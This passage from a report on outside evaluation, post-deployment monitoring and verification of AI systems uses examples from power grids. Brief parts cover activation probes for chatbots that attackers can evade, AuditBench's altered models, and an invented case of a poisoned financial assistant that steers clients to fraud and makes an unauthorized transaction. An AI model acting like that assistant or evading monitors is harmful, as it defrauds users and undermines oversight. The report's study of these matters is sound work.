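Access has mostly depended on agreements with developers. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their work with outside evaluators, though doubts remain about the science and the evaluators' independence. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

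Researchers without an agreement may face claims for breach of copyright, contract or terms of service, according to *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, a report from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. Some people who commented to the agency proposed a safe harbor, a rule that would protect research into AI risks from such claims. The report also notes that an evaluation can expose sensitive data about people who have no part in it.

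American proposals for outside assessment now include state and federal bills, executive actions and plans from the industry itself. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the most prominent signatories. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, and the president of OpenAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text asks companies to set up four layers of control:

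1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

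An external auditor examines the developer's controls, and could assess many of them from logs, incident reports and interviews, without seeing the weights. This is useful because tests of the model alone wouldn't assess those controls. But an auditor could report favorably on the monitoring team without knowing how often the model does something the monitors can't detect.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms in much the same way. It originally had no deadlines, but the six companies agreed to some in early December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable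 for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene the board committee. The auditors may start work a month before the standards they are to audit against exist, and they have no deadline for finishing.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

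The US government also evaluates advanced models before release, but it has published little about how. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to see the policy and received 132 pages of records. Marcus describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. Officials may learn a great deal from these evaluations, but a utility choosing a chatbot can't use results or criteria it hasn't seen.

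The UK has tried to build a market for assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the country and valued their output at about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market. The department predicted that the market would reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes the barriers to adopting AI. That would require growth of about 30 percent a year from 2024. It is unclear whether the current government has kept the plan, since the government website labels the roadmap only as a paper from the Starmer government, which left office in 2026.

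### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Most people who call for outside assessment point to the conflict of interest companies have when they test their own systems. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves." Hiring an outside assessor removes only part of the conflict if the company still chooses and pays the assessor.

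The choice of assessor can distort the evidence even without dishonesty. Suppose any competent assessor would miss a certain serious fault half the time. If a public body picks one assessor at random, a faulty system has a 50 percent chance of a clean report. If the developer hires three who work independently and publishes only the most favorable report, the chance is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. Sound systems get clean reports in both cases. If half of all systems had the fault, one third of those with clean reports would be faulty under the first arrangement and 47 percent under the second. A reader who sees one report can't tell which arrangement produced it unless developers have to register every assessment before it starts.

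Payment can also affect an assessment's scope and tone. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that accepts a narrow scope, helped to design the controls under review and then issues a favorable report. Even if everything in the report is correct, customers might mistake it for an endorsement of the whole system. She criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Her company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord's promise of an "independent" auditor is hard to enforce without a definition.

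Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they begin, use defined criteria and submit their work to independent review. She also recommends accreditation where appropriate, in which another body checks an assessor's competence and impartiality. Accreditation can exclude incompetent assessors, but it doesn't change who pays them. Financial auditing has long had the same problem, because companies pay their own auditors. Casper and colleagues cite American rules that limit the harm by requiring auditors to register with an oversight board, follow common standards and avoid certain conflicts of interest.

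Public bodies could choose assessors and charge developers a fee to pay for them. Developers could then no longer reward a lenient assessor with more work, though the public body would need enough expertise to recognize a good one. The choice of assessor matters in Kim and colleagues' third-party process, which depends heavily on interviews and judgment, because two assessors could reach different ratings from the same conversations.

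Who funded a result matters less if others can reproduce it. Several of the *AuditBench* researchers work at Anthropic, and their auditing agent ran on an Anthropic model. But they released the altered models, the agent and the evaluation framework, so anyone who suspects bias can rerun the comparison. No developer will release an unfinished commercial model for that purpose, and an outsider who examines one may be the only person who ever checks the developer's claims about it.

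## Checking a system after deployment

Evidence gathered before release describes one version of a system under test conditions. It predicts the system's behavior less well as conditions change, even if the model stays the same. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) add that controlled tests can't reproduce the variety of real use. Their NIST report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, draws on three workshops and 87 papers and divides monitoring into six kinds, covering function, infrastructure, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale effects on people. The utility's count of missed peaks covers only function, so it wouldn't reveal that the operators had stopped reading the forecasts.

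### How conditions change

Covariate shift is one form of distribution shift, in which the inputs change but demand responds to them as before. If the training records contain five days above 35 degrees and a new summer has twenty, the forecaster's predictions for those days will be mostly guesswork, even though customers respond to such heat as they always did.

In label shift, outcomes become more or less frequent, but each outcome still comes with the same kinds of input. Suppose the utility's overload classifier catches 90 percent of overloads and gives a false warning on 5 percent of days without one. If overloads occur on 2 percent of days, 27 percent of its warnings are right. If they occur on 6 percent of days, 53 percent are right. Operators who learned to discount the warnings when overloads were rare would be making a mistake if they kept doing so after overloads became more frequent.

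Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, if 30,000 households install air conditioners that draw 2 kilowatts each, electricity demand on a 34-degree evening can be 60 megawatts higher than on an identical evening a year earlier.

The forecast can also change the demand it predicts. Suppose a forecast of 1,300 megawatts leads the utility to ask factories to cut 50, and the meters then record 1,250. The forecast looks 4 percent too high, though demand would have reached 1,300 without the cuts. A model retrained on the recorded figure would forecast 1,250 on the next such day, the utility would not ask the factories to cut, and demand would reach 1,300. The utility can avoid this by logging its requests and adding the estimated cuts back before retraining. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues,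 2025) cites an argument that an effective model should change the world in this way, which would make some shift a sign of success.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The quickest check compares recent inputs with those from the test period, which requires neither outcomes nor access to the model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one input variable at a time by finding the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions. Suppose 40 percent of July days in five years of records stayed below 30 degrees, compared with 20 percent this July, and this is the largest gap at any temperature. With 155 old days and 31 new ones, a gap must exceed 0.27 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so this gap of 0.20 would not be flagged.

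Another common measure, the population stability index, sorts values into bins and adds up (p − q) × ln(p/q), where *p* and *q* are the new and old shares in each bin. The usual alarm threshold is 0.2. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran this index and four other detectors daily for 30 days on census data that had not changed. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. It did so on an average of 1.6 days with 200 records a day, and on none with 300. Chance explains much of this, because with ten bins and a large reference set, the index averages about 9/*n* for *n* new records when nothing has changed, which is 0.18 for 50 records. The utility gets 24 hourly records a day, so it would have to pool at least a week or two of data.

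The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave false alarms on fewer than one day in 30, and raised an alarm on up to 90 percent of days when Singh shifted people's ages. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the inputs together, gave few false alarms but missed nearly every change. Singh concludes that a stricter threshold for multiple features greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables list the same counts with and without it.

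No input test can detect concept drift if the inputs stay the same. After households install air conditioners, for example, the temperatures look normal and only the demand differs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) illustrates this with loan data. When the researchers changed only the recorded outcomes, every monitor that didn't use outcomes gave exactly its baseline reading. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that fraudsters can exploit this weakness by changing their methods without changing the overall pattern of inputs.

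Developers can prepare for concept drift before release. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulate how the data arise, strengthen or weaken one relation in steps, and record the point at which the model's performance becomes unacceptable. The utility might learn that its forecaster still performs acceptably when the response to heat is 15 percent stronger. The method tests only the relations that developers think to vary.

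### Tracking errors when outcomes arrive late

Concept drift shows up in the errors once the true outcomes are known. One large error proves little, so, as *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) explains, drift detectors accumulate evidence over time. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, does this with

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − k)

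where *e* is the day's error and *k* lies between the normal error and the error worth catching. Suppose the forecaster's error normally averages 2.8 percent and the utility wants to catch a rise to 3.8. With *k* at 3.3, the sum grows by about 0.5 a day after the rise, and an alarm set at 5 comes after about ten days. A single day with an error of 6 percent adds 2.7, which disappears within a week of normal days.

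An alarm of this kind often triggers retraining, which *An Overview of the Prospects and Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends for small power networks. But retraining during a heat wave is risky. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) warns that extreme events provide few informative samples and that rapid updates can be unstable.

The utility learns each day's peak by the next morning, but a lender may wait months to find out whether a borrower defaults. If outcomes arrive 30 days late, the alarm that would have come on day 10 comes on day 40.

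### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Importance weighting tries to fill this gap by reweighting old results to match the mix of new inputs. For example, if hot days become more common, a tester can give more weight to the forecaster's failure rate on hot days. The method assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed.

A broken data feed violates that assumption. For example, if the software replaces missing temperatures with 20 degrees during a heat wave, the inputs resemble those from a mild week. Importance weighting then predicts high accuracy even though the forecasts have become useless.

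*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. It compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which matches new records to old ones and assumes that only the way inputs are recorded has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate of the model's F1 score, a measure of classification performance from 0 to 1.

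| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behavior | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join that set half the activity records to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only for the change it assumes, and when both changes occurred, assuming that nothing had changed worked better. Leest and colleagues propose logging each step of the data pipeline, reproducing any observed fault on old records with known outcomes, and adjusting separately for changes among the customers. This approach generally improved the estimates and also shows which repair would restore the most accuracy, but it can't account for faults in steps that nobody logs. Other methods rely on the model's confidence or on agreement between several models, but every estimate made without outcomes needs some assumption,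 as *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) stresses.

### How well different monitors detect harm

Input tests, error charts and importance weighting work on any model. Other monitors need access to a model's internal values or require it to be trained in a particular way. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such monitor, called D3M. It gives a network's last layer a range of plausible weights, draws many versions of the layer from that range, and measures the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the model's usual answers. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rate on ordinary data.

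They tested it against other monitors on three changes known to harm accuracy: heart patients from different hospitals, a new collection of everyday photographs, and tissue slides from different hospitals. The table shows how often each of six monitors raised an alarm after seeing 50 unlabeled cases, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10 percent.

| Monitor | What it uses | Heart patients | Photographs | Tissue slides |
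|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier two-sample test | Inputs | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Black-box shift detection | Model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Internal features | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Deep ensemble | Several trained models | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron | Fine-tuned models and training data | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | Versions of the last layer | 69% | 74% | 99% |

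The classifier test, which trains a second model to tell old inputs from new ones, performed best on the heart-patient data but was almost useless on the photographs, even with access to internal features. The methods based on disagreement between models were more consistent, although D3M's results on the heart-patient data varied widely between runs.

In the few applications where some correct answers are known after deployment, operators can measure part of a system's error directly. In mobile networks, phones send known signals called pilots, which the receiver uses to estimate how the radio channel distorts a transmission. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) hides some pilots from a learned estimator and checks how well it reconstructs them. After a correction for noise, this gives an estimate of the error even though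 nobody knows the true state of the channel. The estimate covers only the hidden pilots, so the error on users' data may differ.

Developers usually monitor chatbots with either a probe on the model's activations or a second language model that reads the text. A second language model works with any chatbot but costs far more. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes for cyberattack requests performed about as well as a language-model monitor at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors fell further when a language model checked the 8 percent of cases where the probe's result was uncertain, though the error bars were wide. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned the probes, and determined attackers could still get past them.

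It is less clear how much a monitor gains from the computations that produced an answer. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors trained on the original activations with monitors trained on activations from reworded or reformatted copies of the same conversations. Monitors with the original activations were consistently better, but they beat the best alternative by at most 0.014 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

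### Keeping false alarms under control

If a monitor runs daily and each test has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97 percent. The control room's rule of three misses in 30 days has a milder form of the same problem. A 2 percent chance of a false alarm per period becomes a 22 percent chance of at least one over twelve separate periods. Operators who get too many false alarms start to ignore them.

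Sequential tests control the risk over the whole life of the monitor. Timans and colleagues use a method called testing by betting. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets each day that the system is exceeding its permitted miss rate ε:

M_t = M_{t−1} × [1 + λ(z_t − ε)]

Here *M* is the money, *z* is 1 on a day with a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. With ε = 0.02 and λ = 5, a miss multiplies the money by 5.9 and any other day multiplies it by 0.9. If the true miss rate is 2 percent, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 5.9 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 1, so the bets make no profit on average. If the alarm goes off when the money reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is then at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs. Two misses in the first five days would trigger the alarm, since 5.9² × 0.9³ is about 25.

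The monitor's balance shrinks while the system works well. After 60 days without a miss, it has 0.002 units left and would need six misses in quick succession to reach 20. The size of each bet can depend on earlier results, so a practical monitor would bet little at first and more after a miss. The guarantee doesn't require the days to be independent, but the chance of a miss on each day, given what came before, must be at most 2 percent. If that chance rises to 20 percent during a heat wave, an alarm is correct about that week even if the annual rate is acceptable.

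This test works on any model, including one that the utility can only query, but it needs true outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a small number of true outcomes with predicted ones to raise alarms sooner under the same kind of guarantee. Other sequential methods rely on stronger assumptions. Darabi and colleagues calibrated a CUSUM detector on 100 periods of normal operation, and it met its false-alarm target in only 113 of 135 simulated cases. Allowing for occasional extreme errors raised that to 128, and also doubling the calibration data raised it to 135.

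### What to redo after a change

Alarms often lead to changes in the system, and each change puts some of the earlier evidence in doubt.

| Change | Evidence in doubt | Work to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Certificates, probes, conformal ranges and the monitors' baselines | Rerun the verifier, check the probes, recalibrate, and test on unseen records |
| Supplier's silent update | All evidence about the old version, from an unknown date | Send fixed queries regularly, and rerun the tests if the answers change |
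| New data feed | Data checks, fault tests and accuracy measured with the old feed | Run both feeds side by side, compare units and gaps, and repeat the system checks |

Retraining usually voids a certificate. The utility can rerun its black-box tests on version 3.3 of the forecaster, but those tests may no longer be suitable. If the vendor retrained on all records up to last month, the training data now includes the held-out year. Version 3.3 may also need humidity readings that the old test records lack. A test suite from before electric cars became common may contain no night with heavy charging.

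A new data feed doesn't change the function the model computes, so a certificate about that function remains true. But the certificate may no longer be relevant if the new readings fall outside the range it covers.

Silent updates are harder to handle because the customer must first notice them. If an update changes 2 percent of a chatbot's answers, a fixed set of 150 queries has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one changed answer. The customer must repeat the queries to tell an update from the chatbot's ordinary randomness. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe also struggled with announced updates, because vendors added features faster than customers could arrange to monitor them.

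Monitors that read a model's internal values also need checking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained such monitors, called probes, on two small language models, updated the models in twelve ways and reran the old probes. Quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory, caused a large drop in probe performance in about 2 percent of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further for a particular use, caused a large drop in 43 to 54 percent. Probes for personal information suffered most. An adjustment that needed no new labels repaired all 111 failures on which Duan tried it, so repairing a probe may take little work once someone knows it is necessary.

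### Fallback, rollback and human takeover

An alarm is useful only if someone has already decided how to respond to it. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and others wanted agreed thresholds for acting. The utility can write its responses into the pipeline before release. A fallback rule switches to a simpler method, rollback restores the previous version, and human takeover hands the forecast to an operator.

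A utility can calculate the threshold for fallback. Suppose the forecaster's error is 2.8 percent when it works and 8 percent after a harmful shift, while the staff's old method always has an error of 4.5 percent. Switching to the old method lowers the error by 3.5 points if the alarm is real and raises it by 1.7 points if the alarm is false. The utility should switch if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1.7/(1.7 + 3.5), or about one third. On hot days, when a shortfall costs more than idle capacity, it should use costs instead of errors in this calculation.

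The measure that triggers the switch must match what users need. Darabi and colleagues' system chose between the learned estimator and a conventional one according to reconstruction error. This gave a lower error than the learned estimator alone. But in a test where conditions changed repeatedly, 33 to 39 percent of data blocks failed to arrive intact, compared with 16 to 17 percent for the conventional estimator alone. A better selection rule reduced the failures to 19 to 20 percent, which was still slightly worse than the conventional estimator alone.

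Rollback helps if the new version caused the problem and the utility has kept the old one in working order. It won't help with the new air conditioners, because the older version was also trained on demand from before they arrived. Human takeover isn't necessarily safer. In the spring trial, operators overrode the model on 12 days, and its forecast was closer than theirs on nine of them. Operators who seldom forecast by hand will lose practice, so the utility could have them make their own forecast once a week and compare the results.

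Monitors can also fail. *Undercurrent* (2026), a tool for running probes on live language models, lets users decide in advance whether to release or block an answer when a probe doesn't respond in time. Blocking suits requests that could do serious harm, but it would needlessly frustrate a customer asking about opening hours.

### Investigating an incident

If a failure causes harm, investigators have to reconstruct what happened, and their access limits what they can conclude. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorized transaction.

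| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's provider | White-box | Someone had poisoned the fine-tuning data | High |
| Financial firm | Grey-box | A document in the assistant's store does not by itself reproduce the behavior | Medium |
| Regulator | Black-box | The assistant's behavior was systematically harmful, from an unknown cause | Low |

The regulator also finds that the provider has already updated the model, so the regulator can't examine the version that did the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped record of the model, settings and retrieved documents behind each output. They also warn that methods for tracing behavior to training data are often approximate in large models. The provider's high confidence therefore deserves some caution, and the provider may also have an interest in the answer.

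Investigators should first collect the evidence that disappears fastest. A model's activations may vanish within a single request, and the full text it received is usually lost unless someone logged it. Logs and document stores last longer but can change, while weights and training data are the most stable. The stable evidence often explains the most, but the people who first notice the harm usually can't get it from the provider. Dehghantanha and Homayoun haven't tested their procedure on a set of real investigations.

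Much of this evidence survives only if the system saves it at the time. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The utility can do the same by storing each day's inputs, the fingerprint of the model file, the forecast and any override. It should save the temperatures exactly as they arrived, because the weather supplier may later correct its archive and erase the error that caused the bad forecast.

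## Evidence from electric power grids

Physical laws define a safe answer to some of the questions grid operators ask, so software can prove properties of a model that answers them. No such law covers other questions, such as how much power customers will use tomorrow, so evidence about models that answer those has to come from tests.

A grid consists of power lines and buses, the points where lines, power plants and customers connect. Operators must match generation to demand at every moment and keep every line, plant and voltage within its limits. Optimal power flow is the calculation that finds the cheapest combination of plant outputs under those conditions. Suppose a city needs 300 megawatts. A hydroelectric plant in the hills charges $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line to the city can carry only 200 megawatts, and a gas plant in the city charges $50. The cheapest safe plan takes 200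 megawatts from the hydroelectric plant and 100 from the gas plant, for $9,000 an hour. On a real grid, power spreads over every available path, so changing one plant's output alters the flow on many lines.

Wind and solar power have made supply less predictable, so operators want to repeat the calculation for many scenarios and closer to real time. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, uses a version that also keeps the grid safe if equipment fails. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the calculation takes so long that ERCOT has to limit its real-time studies. To save time, engineers can solve thousands of cases in advance, train a neural network to predict the solutions, and use its predictions in place of the solver. In the example, the network might predict 210 megawatts from the hills and 90 from the gas plant. That plan costs only $8,700, but it overloads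 the line by 10 megawatts.

### Proven worst cases for the simplified problem

The DC version of optimal power flow treats voltage magnitudes as constant, which makes its equations linear. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, were the first to compute proven worst cases for networks that predict its solutions. They used seven benchmark grids with 9 to 300 buses and let each load vary independently between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum. For each grid, they solved the problem for 100,000 random combinations of loads and used 80 percent of the results to train a network with three layers of 50 units. They then encoded the network and the grid's equations as a mixed-integer program and used a solver to search the whole range of loads for the largest constraint violation.

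The table compares the result with the largest violation among the 100,000 samples, in megawatts. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Grid | Generator limits: worst in data | Generator limits: proven worst | Line limits: worst in data | Line limits: proven worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 39 buses | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 buses | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
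| 118 buses | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 buses | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the largest violation of a generator limit in each test case averaged 8 megawatts. The largest in all the data was 149 megawatts, and the proven worst case was 998 megawatts, or 24 percent of the grid's maximum load. The abstract gives the proven worst case as up to ten times the worst violation found in the data, but for this grid's lines it was 33 times. On the 57-bus grid, the method proved that no combination of loads in the range would overload a line.

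A buyer who judged the networks by cost would not have noticed any of this. On the five smallest grids, the predicted plans cost at most 1.6 to 3.8 percent more than the best ones, depending on the grid. For the two largest grids, the solver couldn't finish the cost calculation within three hours.

The samples missed the worst cases partly because random combinations of many loads rarely come near the extremes. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads. If they were all the same size, total demand would average about 80 percent of the maximum, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and only about one sample in 100,000 would exceed 85 percent. But the permitted range also includes the case where every load is at its maximum.

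Small prediction errors can also add up. The network predicts the output of every generator except one, the slack generator, which makes up the difference between supply and demand. If the predictions for the other 18 generators on the 118-bus grid were each 10 megawatts too low, the slack generator would have to supply an extra 180 megawatts. The slack generator had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 networks, and in 24 networks the worst line violation was on a line connected to its bus.

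The worst cases lay at the edges of the load range, where a network has training examples on only one side. Venzke and colleagues therefore checked the same networks on a narrower range. When they cut 8 percentage points from each end, leaving loads between 68 and 92 percent, every proven worst case on the three grids they examined fell below 20 percent of its original value. An operator who needs the full range could train on a wider one, such as 52 to 108 percent, but above 100 percent the problem often has no solution, so there would be no correct answer to learn from.

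To save time, the researchers treated 56 percent of the units as permanently on or off because those units had not switched in any of the 100,000 samples. This weakens the proofs, since such a unit might still switch at an extreme combination of loads, and the true worst case could then exceed the computed one.

### The full problem, with voltages

The AC problem includes the voltage at every bus and reactive power, which delivers no energy but helps maintain voltages. Its equations are nonlinear because they multiply voltages by currents. Giraud and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network for this problem on benchmark grids of 57 to 793 buses.

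The neural network predicts each generator's output and voltage, and a conventional solver then computes the voltages and flows everywhere else in the grid. The solver starts from a guess, calculates how far it is from balancing supply and demand, corrects it, and repeats until the error is negligible. Bound propagation passes a range of inputs through a fixed sequence of calculations, but the size and number of the solver's corrections depend on the input. The certificates therefore cover the generators' output and voltage but not the flows on the lines.

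The voltage networks predict the voltage at every bus, and multiplication and addition then give the currents and power flows. A verifier can follow a range of loads through all these steps. The voltage networks were also 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than the full calculation, compared with 40 to 140 times for the power networks, which are slowed by their solver. But the multiplication can magnify errors. On a line with very low resistance to changes in current, an error of 0.01 in the predicted voltage can become an error of about 50 in the current, in standardized units.

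The researchers changed the training to reduce the worst cases. At each step, the verification method CROWN computed an upper limit on the violations anywhere in the load range, and the training program adjusted the weights to lower both that limit and the ordinary error. The program began with voltages and currents and added generator output only after 300 of the 1,000 rounds, because generator output is calculated from products of voltage and current, so its range depends on theirs. If a voltage lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and a current between 1 and 3, their product lies between 0.9 and 3.3. Narrowing the voltage to between 0.95 and 1.05 and the current to between 1.5 and 2.5 halves the width of that range.

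The researchers then ran the slower, more exact α,β-CROWN on the trained networks. It can only test whether violations stay below a given threshold, so they tried one threshold after another until they had narrowed down the answer or run out of time. The table shows the lowest threshold they could prove, first for ordinary training and then for training with CROWN. For generators, one unit is 100 megawatts.

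| Grid | Power network: generator output | Voltage network: generator output | Voltage network: line flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 2.37 → 1.31 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 10.96 → 0.00 |
| 118 buses | 6.06 → 1.14 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 8.25 → 0.61 |
| 300 buses | 29.73 → 16.50 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 5.28 → 0.71 |
| 793 buses | 38.86 → 4.11 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 38.33 → 2.12 |

For the power networks, the reduction in the first column ranges from 45 to 89 percent, although the figure in the paper's text is at least 55 percent. The largest reduction in the table is from 3,820 to 4.66 units, but the first figure is so high mainly because the verifier ran out of time with very loose bounds. A violation of 3,820 units would be 382,000 megawatts, on a grid whose customers use about 13,000. In the test data, the largest violation on this grid was 0.75 units with ordinary training and 0.76 with CROWN. The new training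 clearly made the network easier to verify, but the results don't show how much it reduced the true worst case.

Giraud and colleagues call their work the first complete verification of all operating limits for networks on grids of this size. They calculated an upper bound for every kind of violation, but most of these bounds are above zero. They proved that the voltage network never overloads a line on the 57-bus grid. On the 793-bus grid, they could prove only that voltages stay within 0.35 units (35 percent of the normal voltage) of their permitted range. They accept that this margin may be too large for widespread use.

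Generator limits are less of a concern, because an operator can cap a generator's output at its limit. But capping one plant leaves a shortfall for the others to cover, which changes the flows on the lines. The certificate describes the flows that the neural network predicted, so it no longer applies to the changed plan.

The training penalty was also an average over all parts of the grid, so it could leave a few parts with large violations. With the 118-bus voltage network, more than 70 percent of the generator limits had proven violations below 0.5 percent of the plant's capacity, but one generator had a proven violation of almost 11 percent.

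### What the certificates assume

Every certificate in both studies covers loads between 60 and 100 percent of a stated level, so the proof would not apply if loads fell below that range, as they could on a quiet spring night. The range also includes combinations that will probably never occur, such as one district at its maximum while the next is at its minimum, so the proven worst case may never happen. The method of Venzke and colleagues allows any set of loads that linear inequalities can describe, so a utility could exclude such combinations by, for example, limiting the difference between neighboring districts, provided its records justify the limit.

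The proofs also assume a fixed grid layout. Lines fail and crews switch them off for repairs, but these neural networks receive only the loads as input, so they give the same answer whether or not a line is in service. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines. Checking the loss of each one would take about 15 hours at the average time per check that Venzke and colleagues report, and checking every pair would take about two months. Neither study covers limits on how quickly a plant can change its output, which Giraud and colleagues leave for later work.

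The voltage networks add a further assumption, because the voltages they predict don't exactly meet every customer's demand. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1 percent of total demand, but on the 793-bus grid, the network trained with CROWN had a mismatch of 1.3 percent, or about 170 megawatts. Surpluses and shortages partly cancel in that total. At individual loads, the average mismatch was 15 percent for ordinary power and 28 percent for reactive power. The certificate for line flows therefore describes a grid that delivers somewhat different amounts of power than customers demand, so the actual flows would differ from the certified ones.

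Neural networks for power grids avoid this problem because their solver balances supply and demand exactly. The solver prevents a full certificate, but it also reveals any violation before an operator acts on the answer. This check is model-agnostic because it uses only the neural network's predictions. If the neural network is 40 times faster than the full calculation, and the operator runs the full calculation for the one answer in 50 that fails the check, the average time is 1/40 + 1/50, or 4.5 percent of the original, which is about 22 times faster.

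Such checks are often more practical than a certificate, but failures may cluster on the most stressed days, when the operator would repeatedly have to wait for the full calculation. Failures do occur. On the 300-bus grid, the power network's largest line violation in the test data was 1.2 units with ordinary training and 1.77 with CROWN. With a certificate, the operator can know in advance how bad failures could get, but for line flows only the voltage network has one.

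### Forecasts have no limit to prove

Unlike a line limit, the correctness of a utility's demand forecast cannot be written down as a property to prove, because no equation gives the demand that thousands of households will create at 6 p.m. tomorrow. A verifier can prove that forecasts stay within a range or rise with summer heat, but the evidence that they are correct has to be statistical, and it depends on tomorrow's customers behaving much like yesterday's.

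In spring 2020, lockdowns closed offices, schools and factories within days, while the temperatures and dates that forecasting models use as inputs stayed normal. Suppose this cut a city's peak demand from 1,200 to 1,020 megawatts. A model that still forecast 1,200 would be 18 percent too high, six times the utility's limit on average error. The model's 2019 test results and a certificate about its range of outputs would both still be true. The control room's count of misses would raise an alarm on the third day. Because recent demand is one of the model's inputs, its forecasts would then start to fall, at a speed that depends on how much weight it had learned to give that input.

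Data centers could cause the next such change. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) point out that a data center's demand depends on the computing its users request, which has little to do with the weather or the time of day. A forecasting model that uses only weather and time of day can't predict when a large center will start or stop a job, however long its records are.

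ERCOT has built one tool to forecast large flexible loads and another to forecast the charge left in the grid's batteries. Both forecast the next two hours, the next day and the next week, and update every hour. They average the forecasts of seven kinds of model, and a neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes. But models trained on the same historical data can all fail together, as redundant programs can, so their agreement is weak evidence that a forecast will stay accurate when customers change their behavior.

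### What grid operators use and how they test it

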